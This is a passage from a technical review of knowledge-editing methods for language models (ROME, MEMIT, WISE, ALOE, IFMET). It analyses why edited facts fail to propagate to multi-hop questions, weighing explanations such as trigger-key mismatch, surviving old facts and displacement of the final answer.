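Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derive a threshold of this kind, assuming for simplicity that the edited layer reaches the output through a single attention layer. A larger write would lower the share needed, but it would also add more to every unrelated key that overlaps with $k^*$. For example, they found that the keys for Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant overlap.

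In a real model $C$ is not the identity, and a key's cosine with $k^*$ can then be a very poor guide to how much of the write the key receives. In a two-dimensional example, $k^* = (4, 3)$ and ordinary keys vary much more in the first number than in the second, so $C$ has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key $(5, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $k^*$ but receives only 12.5% of the write, because what it shares with $k^*$ is common to most keys. The key $(0, 5)$ has a lower cosine, 0.6, but receives 150%.

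A hidden state that contains Spain may not produce a matching key, because the MLP computes the key from everything in the state at that position. At the last position of the Barcelona question, the state also contains the relation "capital" and whatever else the model uses to predict the next word. The logit lens could therefore show "Spain" clearly even where $g$ is small.

### The gate account of early and late edits

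Yao and colleagues describe edits in early and late layers with a single equation. The output of the edited MLP is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x),$$

where $x$ is the input to the output matrix, $\delta(x)$ is what the edit adds, and the gate $G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ represents the edited entity and 0 otherwise. WISE has a real threshold of this sort. For ROME the on-off gate is an idealisation, since its correction varies smoothly with $g$.

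This account explains two opposite failures. A ROME-style edit does not activate in the second hop if Spain is first represented above the edited layer, as in the depth argument. A WISE-style edit near the top of the model acts too late to change a fact that the model uses in earlier layers. In "the mayor of the capital of Spain", the lower layers may have already retrieved Madrid, and even Madrid's mayor, before the edit can act.

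Yao and colleagues compared the two methods on first-hop and second-hop edits. The table gives accuracy on the whole question, in per cent.

| Model and position of the edit | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first hop | 16.66 | 49.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, second hop | 7.81 | 67.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first hop | 10.57 | 8.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, second hop | 8.33 | 33.59 |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, though the difference for ROME in Qwen is only about two points. The WISE result in Llama is harder to explain, because about half of the first-hop edits succeed, when nearly all should fail if the first hop were over before a late edit could act. Both Llama figures for WISE also exceed the 38.2% it scored on single hops in MQuAKE-CF, so they probably come from easier questions. Without scores on the direct questions, we can't tell how much of each difference comes from weaker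 edits.

For ROME, this explanation requires Spain to appear only after the edited layer has run. Yao and colleagues' layer figures cast some doubt on this in Qwen. They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the end of the first-hop phrase, in two-hop questions that the unedited model answered correctly. It was first detected at layer 4.3 on average, and ROME edited layer 5. So in many questions the entity was probably present when the edited layer ran, yet second-hop edits rarely worked. Either the key at that position didn't match, or later layers didn't use what the edit wrote there. The comparison is rough, because the two results may come from different questions and Patchscopes is noisy in the lowest layers, but it suggests that timing isn't the only problem.

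Yao and colleagues also edited models to give Korean instead of Japanese as Japan's official language, and plotted the target answer's rank in the vocabulary at the last position for each layer. In the MEMIT-edited model, the answer climbed gradually through the middle and later layers, as in the unedited model but earlier. In the WISE-edited model, it jumped towards the top at layer 29. The plot shows where each edit takes effect when the question names Japan. Showing that a gate stays closed would require the same plot for a two-hop question, with the edited and unedited curves overlapping.

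A climb in rank in the middle layers is also weak evidence of an edit. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts through an unedited LLaMA 7B and tracked both the original answer and the one an editor would want to insert. At the last position, both answers rose steeply in rank in the middle layers, which Shi and colleagues attribute to attention bringing in every answer that fits the relation. The two diverged only in the next layers up, where the original answer kept rising and the other fell. "Korean" would therefore probably climb in the middle layers even in an unedited model.

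### Rewordings already weaken the trigger

He and colleagues measured how much rewording a prompt changes the key at the subject's name. They compared GPT-J's keys for the original editing prompt and a reworded version, using the first 500 instances of MQuAKE. The average cosine similarity between the two keys fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. This decline closely matches the drop in accuracy on reworded questions when the edit is made at deeper layers.

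These are single-hop rewordings that still name the subject. A reworded prompt changes the key at "Spain" only through the words before the name, which is a much smaller change than removing the name.

They are also raw cosines, without $C$, and do not translate into shares of the write. He and colleagues compared the keys of two prompts, whereas ROME's $k^*$ is an average over many texts that end in the name. Suppose every such key is a common part $s$ plus a deviation $d$ caused by the preceding words, and the deviations are unrelated to $s$ and to each other. Averaging cancels the deviations, so $k^*$ is roughly $s$. With $C$ as the identity, a reworded key then has

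$$g(s+d) = \frac{s^\top (s+d)}{s^\top s} = 1.$$

Two prompts could both receive the full write even if their keys had a cosine of only 0.5. Real deviations are evidently more harmful than this, since edits do fail on rewordings, but a drop in cosine from 0.80 to 0.50 does not necessarily mean that the write shrinks from 80% to 50% of its full size.

Yan and colleagues included $C$. For 100 CounterFact facts in Llama 2, they calculated the numerator of $g$, $k^\top C^{-1}k^*$, and normalised it so that the original key scored 1. The result should be close to $g$. Rephrasing the subject's name or shuffling its tokens usually lowered the value below 0.4, sometimes to the level of random keys. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt gave values between 0.2 and 0.9. One of their edits moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica, and it often fails when the prompt calls the country "Republic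 of Slovenia".

This is better evidence than the raw cosines that a ROME-style trigger is narrow. Most of the damage came from changing the name, whereas He and colleagues kept the name in their prompts and changed the wording around it.

### Keys at the second hop

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates standard tests of editing with the musician Prince. After an edit to the stored fact about Prince's sibling, one test changes the name in the prompt, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment, and the model must name the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". In another test, the model must name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, so it has to produce Prince's key, or something like it, without reading any part of his name.

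None of these studies measures $g$ or the raw cosine in that case. One might expect $g$ to be lower still, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their small transformer learned a common representation of each entity across different facts, which could bring the key for an inferred Spain close to the key for a named one.

The closest result comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), which traces the bridge entity's representation through the layers of Qwen2.5. Aligning that representation at layer 10, where the second hop starts reading the bridge entity, gave an accuracy of 0.57–0.59, compared with 0.62–0.71 for aligning it where the second hop finishes reading. This supports the idea that the form of the bridge entity matters when the model uses it, but it doesn't show how well the key at the second hop matches the key of a ROME-style edit.

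The missing measurement would be easy to make because it does not require an edit. A researcher could compute $k^*$ for Spain in every layer, run the unedited model on the Barcelona question, and calculate $g$ at each position. Questions that lead to France would show how high $g$ is for the wrong country. If $g$ is near zero in layer 5 but high in the layers where Spain is prominent, timing explains why an early edit does not activate. If $g$ is also low in those layers, moving the edit deeper can't solve the problem by itself.

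### Writing an edit and addressing it

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) divides editing into a write problem (what to add to the model's output) and an address problem (which hidden states should receive it). In ROME, the factor $C^{-1}k^*$ already serves as an address, but ROME computes it from the subject's key instead of training it to cover every question that should trigger the edit.

ALOE gives each edit a learned address vector and a write vector inside one MLP layer, with a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the current hidden state matches the address. The training examples include paraphrases, which should open the gate, and questions about a different relation of the same subject, which should not. For example, an edit to someone's birthplace should respond to rewordings of the birthplace question but not to a question about the person's employer.

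The researchers inserted 839 CounterFact edits into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and examined the gates on 256 cases. The gates averaged 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings. Across three models and three data sets, edits worked on 95.5–99.9% of the original requests but on 21.7–47.2% of rephrasings. The stored content was therefore usable in nearly every case, but most rephrasings did not activate it. This is the clearest published demonstration that the weights can contain an edit that a given prompt does not activate.

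Closed gates and failures don't match perfectly, though. With an average gate of 0.057, at most about 11% of rephrasings can have had a gate of 0.5 or more, and even the lowest success rate is nearly twice that. If the 256 cases are typical, some edits worked with a gate that was less than half open. Li and colleagues also found cases where the gate opened but the model still produced the wrong answer, which they class as write failures.

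A further test changed the address while keeping the data, layer and write budget fixed. The researchers normally adjust each address to the hidden states that occur while the model generates text, which differ from those that occur while it reads a ready-made prompt. Skipping this step lowered the success rate by 55.0 percentage points, even on the original requests. An address that fits one kind of state can therefore fail on another, even for the same fact, and an inferred entity may well pose the same difficulty.

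Li and colleagues didn't test ALOE on multi-hop questions, so their results cannot show that second-hop failures are address failures. ALOE's gates also shut more sharply than ROME's linear trigger, because ALOE sets low values to exactly zero while ROME lets small amounts through.

### Shared parameters as a rival explanation

An edit might instead spread to a related fact to the extent that the model uses the same weights for both. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how each weight would have to change to make the answer more likely. Their measure is the cosine between the gradients of two facts,

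$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

where $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the edited fact, $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact, and $\theta$ stands for the weights.

Qin and colleagues used RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues for *ripple effects*, the changes that an edit should cause in related facts. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also change the language he speaks. Qin and colleagues report from earlier work that such changes rarely succeed more than 50% of the time, while direct edits typically succeed over 90% of the time. In their own tests with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the correlation between gradient similarity and the spread of an edit reached 0.85.

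Gradient similarity isn't fully separate from key similarity. For an MLP's output matrix at a single position, the gradient is a column $u$ times the row $k^\top$, where $u$ shows how the MLP's output would have to change. The cosine between two such gradients is therefore

$$\cos(u_x k_x^\top,\ u_y k_y^\top) = \cos(u_x, u_y)\,\cos(k_x, k_y).$$

If the keys have a cosine of 0.8 and the desired changes have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine of the gradients is their product, 0.4. With several positions and layers the sum is more complicated, but similar keys still contribute to similar gradients. A high correlation for GradSim is therefore consistent with an edit spreading through its key.

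The correlation may also be misleading. Qin and colleagues' plots show two clusters, which they think are successful and unsuccessful edits. A difference between the clusters can produce a high overall correlation even if the measure predicts little within each one. Their account of the failures is also inconsistent. They say that failures go with low gradient similarity, but "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" have very similar gradients, and edited models wrongly answer "Syria" to both. High similarity seems to predict that an edit will spread, whether or not it should.

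Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, compared the two measures by applying five editing methods to GPT-J and sorting the edits into thirds, once by the raw cosine between the edited fact's key and the keys of related facts, and once by gradient similarity in the edited layer. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same changed from right to wrong.

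For most methods, more of the desired changes occurred when gradient similarity was higher. The rate also rose with key similarity, but it peaked at moderate similarity and could fall for very similar keys. Huang and colleagues attribute this fall to facts that have similar keys but need different new answers. The fall is expected from the formula for $g$, because a perfectly matching key receives the whole write, which contains "Hartford" even when the correct answer is Hartford's mayor. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited one.

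That damage is consistent with a trigger tied to the subject's name. The key at "Spain" may be almost the same in "The capital of Spain" and "The currency of Spain", so an edit to the capital can also disrupt the model's recall of the currency. The same edit can fail to activate when a question implies Spain without naming it.

These correlations do not establish why an edit fails in the second hop. Huang and colleagues call their patterns correlational, and Qin and colleagues say they have not established causation. Both measures come from the unedited model, and both could depend on something else that helps an edit spread, such as how often the two facts occurred together in training. If key similarity were low in the Barcelona questions that fail, the correlation would be the same whether Spain had not yet appeared or had appeared in an unfamiliar form.

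Experiments that change the trigger itself are more informative. Yan and colleagues trained an adapter to produce similar keys for different versions of a subject, and success on their rephrasing, shuffling and long-context tests rose by up to 66.4 percentage points. This result and the change of address in ALOE are good evidence that a mismatched trigger causes failures in questions that state the subject.

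For an inferred subject, an equally direct test would rescale the write at the second hop. If $g$ is 0.25 at that point, multiplying the edit's contribution by four restores the full write without changing the question or the rest of the hidden state. If the answer then switched from "Madrid" to "Hartford", the original write was too weak, provided that writes of the same size from unrelated edits do not change the answer. But ROME's new value was optimized to work at the word "Spain", where higher layers can still pass it on to the end of the prompt, so even a full write may have little effect at another position.

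## Competition between the old fact, the new fact and the final answer

An edit can reach the second hop at full strength and still not change the answer if something else in the model outweighs it. In the Barcelona question, the old fact may support "Madrid" more strongly than the edit supports "Hartford". For "the mayor of the capital of Spain", the model may correctly retrieve Hartford but then output "Hartford" instead of the mayor's name. This second error lowers the same accuracy scores as activation blockage, but it is a different failure.

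### Telling a strong old fact from a missing new one

A wrong "Madrid" looks the same whether the new fact was missing or outweighed. Comparing the final scores of the edited and unedited models can separate the two cases. Let $O$ be the lead of "Madrid" over "Hartford" in the unedited model, and $N$ the amount by which the edit shifts that difference towards "Hartford". The edited model prefers "Hartford" when $N$ exceeds $O$. With $d$ for the direct question and $t$ for the two-hop question, the margin that "Hartford" loses between them is

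$$(N_d - O_d) - (N_t - O_t) = (N_d - N_t) + (O_t - O_d).$$

The first bracket on the right is the part of the edit's effect that is missing in the two-hop question, and the second is the extra strength of the old answer in that question. The invented scores below show how either one can produce the same wrong answer.

| | Direct question | Two-hop question, new fact missing | Two-hop question, new fact outweighed |
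|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "Madrid" before the edit ($O$) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shift caused by the edit ($N$) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| "Hartford" minus "Madrid" after the edit | +4 | −5 | −2 |

If the new fact is written at half strength, for example because the key matches poorly, the result falls between the last two columns, and both explanations can be partly right. A small $N_t$ could also mean either that the model never retrieved the new fact or that it retrieved it in the middle layers and suppressed it later. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to track the support for "Hartford" through the layers on the two-hop question and check whether it first rises above its level in the unedited model and then falls back.

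### What remains of the old fact

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, hypothesise that the failure occurs because part of the old fact stays in the model after an edit and a multi-hop question reactivates it. An earlier version of their work, *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), gives the example of a model edited to name Biden instead of Obama as president of the United States. The edited model answers "Michelle" when asked for the president's wife.

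To test the hypothesis, they measured how strongly an edited model still favours the old object when it answers the direct question. Their *Retain Score* is

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{D_o - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $D_o$ is the final score of the old object, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the whole vocabulary. In the unedited GPT-J, facts with a higher Retain Score were also facts that the model more often answered correctly, which suggests that the measure tracks how well a model knows something.

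They then edited GPT-J with ROME on MQuAKE, added up the Retain Scores of all the edits in each instance, and grouped the instances by the total. As the total rose, the edited model gave the old answer to the multi-hop question more often and the correct new answer less often.

The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but other factors could also produce it. A well-known fact probably has a high score both before and after an edit, and the unedited model probably answers more multi-hop questions about well-known facts. Old answers would then be more common at high Retain Scores even if the residue of the old fact had no effect. Comparing instances that the unedited model answered equally well would remove this problem. Adding up the scores creates another problem, because an instance with three edits tends to have a higher total than an instance with one and also gives the model more new facts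 to chain. The score also comes from the direct question, so it doesn't measure how active the old fact is during the multi-hop question.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues built an editing method on this idea. It lowers the old object's score while writing the new one, and they report that it improves multi-hop accuracy.

He and colleagues found a similar residue after ROME edits to GPT-J. The original answer was still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases, apparently when they asked about the edited facts directly. It is unclear how much of this is memory of the old fact, because the ten most probable continuations of "The capital of Spain is" would presumably include several cities in any model. The figure needs a comparison with cities that were never the right answer.

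### Old answers that return when the prompt changes

In *superficial editing*, an edited model reverts to the old answer under certain prompts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* tested this by placing text before the direct question. The text was a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object repeated, or a question that mentions it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Without the added text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer in 95–100% of cases after edits with the four methods below. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it returned to the old answer when the text was added, for facts from CounterFact.

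| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates come from difficult cases, because the researchers kept only facts for which the added text had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND give the old answer again. A random sample of edits would give lower rates.

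They used activation patching to find where the reversal happens, running the edited model on each question with and without the added text, then copying one hidden state at a time from the run with the text into the run without it. At the last token of the subject, copying had its main effect in the early layers, where it made the new answer less probable. At the last position of the prompt, the main effect was in the later layers, where copying made the old answer more probable than the new one.

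The logit lens showed that the added text made the new object less probable at the subject's position in early layers (5 to 15, for example), but the old object still ranked below the new one there. The old answer must therefore have gained its lead elsewhere.

At the last position, some attention layers near the top of the network raised the probability of the old object, while the MLPs lowered it. When the researchers set the output of the most important attention layers to zero, patching no longer put the old answer ahead. They then switched off every individual attention head whose output gave the old object a probability above 0.1 under the logit lens. The table shows the average probability of each answer, in per cent, in the run with the added text.

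| Model and editing method | Old answer, heads on | Old answer, heads off | New answer, heads on | New answer, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

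The heads contribute to the reversal but don't account for all of it, because the old answer stays ahead on average in all six rows. Some of the effect also follows from how the researchers chose the heads. Removing heads that write the old object is bound to lower its probability, and other answers have to gain what it loses.

A further analysis split the output of each head into separate directions,

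$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i,$$

where the vectors $u_i$ are the left singular vectors of the head's output matrix and the numbers $\lambda_i$ depend on the input. In one head in layer 27 of the ROME-edited Llama model, the researchers combined the 5% of directions that contributed most to the old object. The old object was among the five most probable tokens for this combination in 64.4% of cases, and the new object in 4.6%. Across the models, removing the top 5% or 10% of directions lowered the probability of the old answer by about 5 to 13 points. The contrast between the two objects is again partly built in, since the researchers picked the directions for their contribution to the old one.

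It is doubtful how far these results apply to multi-hop questions, because the added text is about the old object and usually names it. A late attention head could copy "Joe Biden" from the prompt without the model recalling anything about the presidency from its weights. The finding that the old object does not build up at the subject's position fits copying at least as well as recall. The Barcelona question, by contrast, never mentions Madrid, so no head can copy it from the prompt.

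### Suppressed or overwritten

How the new answer normally comes to dominate a direct question is easier to establish. *The Anatomy of an Edit* divides the log-probability of an answer $y$ into contributions from the attention part and the MLP of each layer, then compares the edited model with the original:

$$\Delta C_{\ell,c}(y) = C_{\ell,c}^{\text{edit}}(y) - C_{\ell,c}^{\text{base}}(y),$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $c$ is either attention or the MLP. A positive value for "Hartford" means that the component supports it more after the edit, and a negative value for "Madrid" means that the component supports it less.

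The researchers averaged these differences over successful edits made with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt, in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. All four methods showed a similar pattern. Attention in the middle and later layers provided most of the added support for the new object, while attention and MLPs in the middle layers together reduced support for the old one. MLPs did little to promote the new object in GPT-2 XL and helped modestly in Llama 2.

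The method adds up components' contributions without changing the model, so it can't show that any one component is necessary. It also covers only direct questions on which the edit worked. On 120 edits from RippleEdits, the ROME-edited models correctly answered 20–22% of questions that use the edited fact as the first hop and 0–4% of those that use it as the second. Running the same analysis on these failures would show whether attention still promotes the new object.

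Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT work by redirecting attention. On their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, attention in later layers takes up too much of it, and the old fact stays in the model but no longer reaches the output. They call this *overattention*.

Holmov and colleagues' main evidence is that many different edits depend on the same weights. Switching off one fixed set of weights, between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited matrix, reversed most edits in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. On facts not used to choose the weights, the models again preferred the old object to the new one in 68–82% of cases. When those weights were kept switched off during editing, the success rate of ROME fell from 98% to 38%. They call the mechanism necessary, although some edits still succeeded without it.

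The case for overattention itself is weaker. Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each component adds to the score of the object. In GPT-2 XL, the contribution of the edited MLP rose from 0.13 to 4.55 after a ROME edit, 35 times as much, and attention contributions rose in the layers above it. In Llama, attention contributions rose mainly in layers 19 to 21. But an attention layer can contribute more without directing more attention to the edited position. Its output at the last position is roughly

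$$a = \sum_j \alpha_j V h_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention that goes to position $j$, $h_j$ is the hidden state there, and $V$ stands for the head's fixed matrices. If an edit makes the part of $h_j$ that encodes "Hartford" many times larger, the output for "Hartford" grows even when every $\alpha_j$ stays the same. Switching off the weights that write the signal would shrink the attention contribution for the same reason. Showing that an edit redirects attention requires measuring the shares $\alpha_j$.

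They also infer that later MLPs still process the old fact, because the MLP contributions look broadly similar for original and edited facts. But they appear to compare support for the old object in the original model with support for the new object in the edited model. If so, similar curves do not show that the edited model's MLPs still support "Madrid". The Llama results also need caution, because the average probability of the new object after a ROME edit is only about 0.0002, which is hard to reconcile with successful edits. The researchers may have measured the probability of the wrong token, such as the name without its preceding space.

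*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that old facts survive editing. The researchers left the edited weights alone and changed only the input. When they added an input learned from other edits, the models returned to their pre-edit prediction for 80.07% of held-out edited facts, averaged over GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and over five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A version of the added input written in ordinary text tokens recovered the pre-edit prediction for 49.0%.

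The added input was the same for every fact, so the answers to the held-out questions must have come from the edited weights. Baser and colleagues conclude only that editing may suppress facts without making them unrecoverable. Two details support this caution. They counted a recovery whenever the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's, even if that prediction was wrong. The technique also improved factual recall in unedited models by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting, so some of its effect may come from better general recall rather than from undoing the edit.

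Editing a model is therefore not a safe way to delete information such as personal details from it. This is hardly surprising for ROME, which only adds a correction to one matrix.

The old fact's survival explains less about the multi-hop failures than Holmov and colleagues suggest. They write that suppression explains why edits do not propagate, but they tested no multi-hop questions. Whatever the explanation, the model can answer the Barcelona question with "Madrid" only if some route to the old fact survives. The model also falls back on the surviving old fact if the second hop runs above the edited layer or if its key doesn't match the edit. The recovery results therefore show that $O$ can be large after an edit, but they don't measure $N$, the strength of the new fact at the second hop.

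### When the new object takes the place of the answer

A first-hop edit can fail in the opposite way, because the new object is too strong. He and colleagues looked for this in their two-hop tests on GPT-J with ROME. They first counted the questions that the model answered correctly. They then excluded the answer to the first hop (Hartford, in the mayor question) from the model's possible outputs and counted again. Any additional correct answer must have been next in line behind the first-hop answer. The share of displaced answers is

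$$\text{displaced} = \frac{C_{\text{without}} - C_{\text{with}}}{C_{\text{without}}},$$

where $C_{\text{with}}$ and $C_{\text{without}}$ are the numbers of correct answers with and without the first-hop answer among the possible outputs.

| Edited layers | Correct answers | Correct with the first-hop answer excluded | Displaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 125 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 85 | 121 | 29.8 |
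| 10 | 69 | 113 | 38.9 |
| 15 | 61 | 84 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 28 | 30 | 6.7 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23 | 52 | 55.8 |

After an edit in layer 5, the edited object blocked 29.8% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model. With the object excluded, the number of correct answers rises to 121, close to the unedited model's 125. On these figures, displacement accounts for almost all of the loss from a layer-5 edit. In those cases the model retrieved the new fact and used it in the second hop, but output the edited object instead of the final answer.

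The other rows show that problems besides displacement also reduce accuracy. An edit in layer 20 causes little displacement, yet the model still answers few questions correctly, as expected, since this edit often fails even on reworded direct questions. Writing the same fact into six layers causes the most displacement, but excluding the object brings the count only to 52. General damage to the model may explain the rest of the loss, since GPT-J's text was also much more repetitive after these edits.

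The counts don't match the accuracies that He and colleagues report for the same edits. Their accuracy for the layer 5 edit is 28.3% of 240 questions, or 68 correct answers, but the count is 85. For the six-layer edit, they report 23.3%, or 56 correct answers, but the count is 23. They probably scored the two tests differently. Since the reported accuracy is lower than the count for one edit and higher for the other, the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast with the unedited model.

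ROME's training objective makes this kind of error likely because it sets no upper limit on how strongly the edit promotes "Hartford". In tests by Holmov et al., GPT-2 XL gave the original objects an average probability of 4.5% before editing and gave the new objects 87% after ROME edits. A signal that strong may dominate the output even when the question requires a further step. He et al. similarly suggest that ROME adds a competing signal strong enough to override the old fact, and that this signal then overrides the answers to later hops.

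In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited a model to change the fashion designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked it for the official currency and the capital of his home country. The model had answered both questions correctly before the edit, but afterwards it answered "China". The researchers traced the error to a *mover head*, an attention head that carries information from the subject to the last position. This head carried the answer to the second hop before the edit and "China" after it.

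The same work shows how a ROME edit reaches the output when the model is asked a direct question. After an edit with "Intel" as the new object, a mover head in layer 15 that had copied the word "controller" from the subject carried "Intel" instead. The edited model also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server, so the signal was strong enough to affect an unrelated question.

The Mugler case is a single example, and the original answers may not have involved two hops. The researchers found that the unedited model could still answer a multi-hop question when they removed the text of the first hop. If the head originally moved a direct association between Mugler and Paris, the edit replaced a shortcut rather than interrupting a chain of reasoning. It is also unclear whether the edited model ever computed "Beijing". The test by He and colleagues could settle that, since excluding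 "China" from the outputs would show what came next.

### Measurements made during two-hop questions

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* comes closest to separating competition from failed retrieval, because it examines hidden states in edited models while they answer two-hop questions. Most of the edits use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The main test has 213 questions that use the edited fact as the first hop. The fine-tuned models could state 97–100% of the new facts but answered about 30% of these questions correctly, while the unedited models correctly answered 51–54% of the original versions.

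In 25% to 56% of the errors, the model answered with the new object, typically giving "Japan" when the question asked for the head of state of a person's new country. The hidden states suggest a cause other than the displacement that He and colleagues measured, although the outputs alone look like displacement. In Qwen2.5 7B, the second hop finishes reading the bridge entity at layer 24. The state there was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and in only 38% after fine-tuning. So the edited model readily output "Japan", but its second hop was mostly still using the old country.

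The next test replaced the hidden state at the bridge phrase with the unedited model's representation of the new entity, taken from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, to 35–45% in Llama 3 and to 45–51% in Qwen3. Inserting the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy.

That last control suggests that in most of these errors the edited model had never found the right head of state. If it had found the answer and "Japan" was merely blocking it, the right answer should often have come through when an unrelated entity was inserted, because the insertion removes whatever the edit had written at that position. It rarely did. The control isn't perfect, because the unrelated entity introduces a wrong answer of its own.

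Competition may still explain part of the loss. The same replacement gave 68%, 57% and 58% in the unedited models, 7 to 22 points higher than in the edited models. Both kinds of model had the correct bridge entity at that point, so something else about the edit was interfering. This could be the strong tendency to output the new object or general damage from fine-tuning.

The balance may differ for locate-then-edit methods, which do not train every layer. After AlphaEdit edits in Qwen2.5, the bridge state was closer to the new entity in 68% of the layers where the second hop reads it, and the model answered 53% of the questions correctly. Because the right entity is in place more often, displacement could account for a larger share of the remaining errors, which would fit the results for ROME in layer 5. However, He and colleagues measured only outputs, and nobody has combined their exclusion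 test with a measurement of the bridge state.

For second-hop edits, such as the one in the Barcelona question, fine-tuned models did surprisingly well, correctly answering 81–89% of the questions whose final answer is the new object. The surviving old fact can therefore be overcome. But the models may have produced many of these answers without the right reasoning. A model that outputs "Hartford" for too many countries would also answer the Barcelona question correctly, and the fine-tuned models kept only 26–42% of their previously correct answers for other subjects of the same relation.

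AlphaEdit is much more selective. Models edited with it kept nearly all of those other answers, but gave the new answer in only 2–12% of cases when they had to infer the edited subject. None of these studies tracked the old and new objects through the layers in such cases, so they don't directly show whether the new fact was missing or outweighed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested PMET edits at the end of the chain in GPT-J. The edits did not make new answers more common, and they made old ones only slightly rarer. The old answer's lead must vary considerably between questions, so an edit that added substantial support for the new answer should have changed the result at least where that lead was smallest. The lack of any increase is indirect evidence that the new fact is missing at the second hop, rather than present but outweighed.

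## What attempted repairs show about the cause

If a particular obstacle causes an edit to fail in a two-hop question, removing that obstacle should let the model use the new fact. Researchers have based several editing methods on different explanations of the failure, so the methods' results also test those explanations.

However, each of these methods also changes how the new fact is written into the weights. Accuracy may rise because the method removes an obstacle that blocked the ordinary edit, or because it writes the fact along an extra route that the test questions happen to use. A rough check is to compare the edited model's accuracy with the unedited model's accuracy on the original questions. Removing an obstacle should bring the edited model back to about that level, so a much higher score suggests that the repair added something new.

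### A second edit in deeper layers

According to the depth argument, the Barcelona question fails because the layers that look up Spain's capital in the second hop still hold "Madrid". Zhang and colleagues built IFMET (Interpretability-Guided Furtherance Model Editing in a Transformer) to update those layers too. It applies PMET to GPT-J twice:

1. The first edit is the usual one. It uses the prompt "The capital city of Spain is" and changes layers 3 to 8, with the key taken at the last token of "Spain".
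2. The second edit uses a two-hop prompt, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". It changes layers 16 to 20, with the key taken at the last position of the prompt, where the model should output "Hartford".

The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-J gave the new and old answers on the 3,000 MQuAKE instances when it did not write out its reasoning.

| Position of the edits | New answer, unedited | New answer, PMET | New answer, IFMET | Old answer, PMET | Old answer, IFMET |
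|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | 6.0 | 12.1 | 20.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| Middle | 16.9 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| End | 7.0 | 6.5 | 33.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |

The repair works well for edits at the end of the chain. The 33.4% success rate is about three quarters of the unedited model's, which gave the old answer to 44.3% of these questions.

Edits in the middle of the chain show no improvement, although the model has to infer their subjects too. This counts against a simple version of the depth argument. The second edit trains the last position to output the new object, which is the right answer only if no further hop follows. The edit may therefore supply a final answer rather than a fact the model can use in the next hop. Alternatively, layers 16 to 20 may be too late for a middle hop, because the model still has to look up another fact afterwards.

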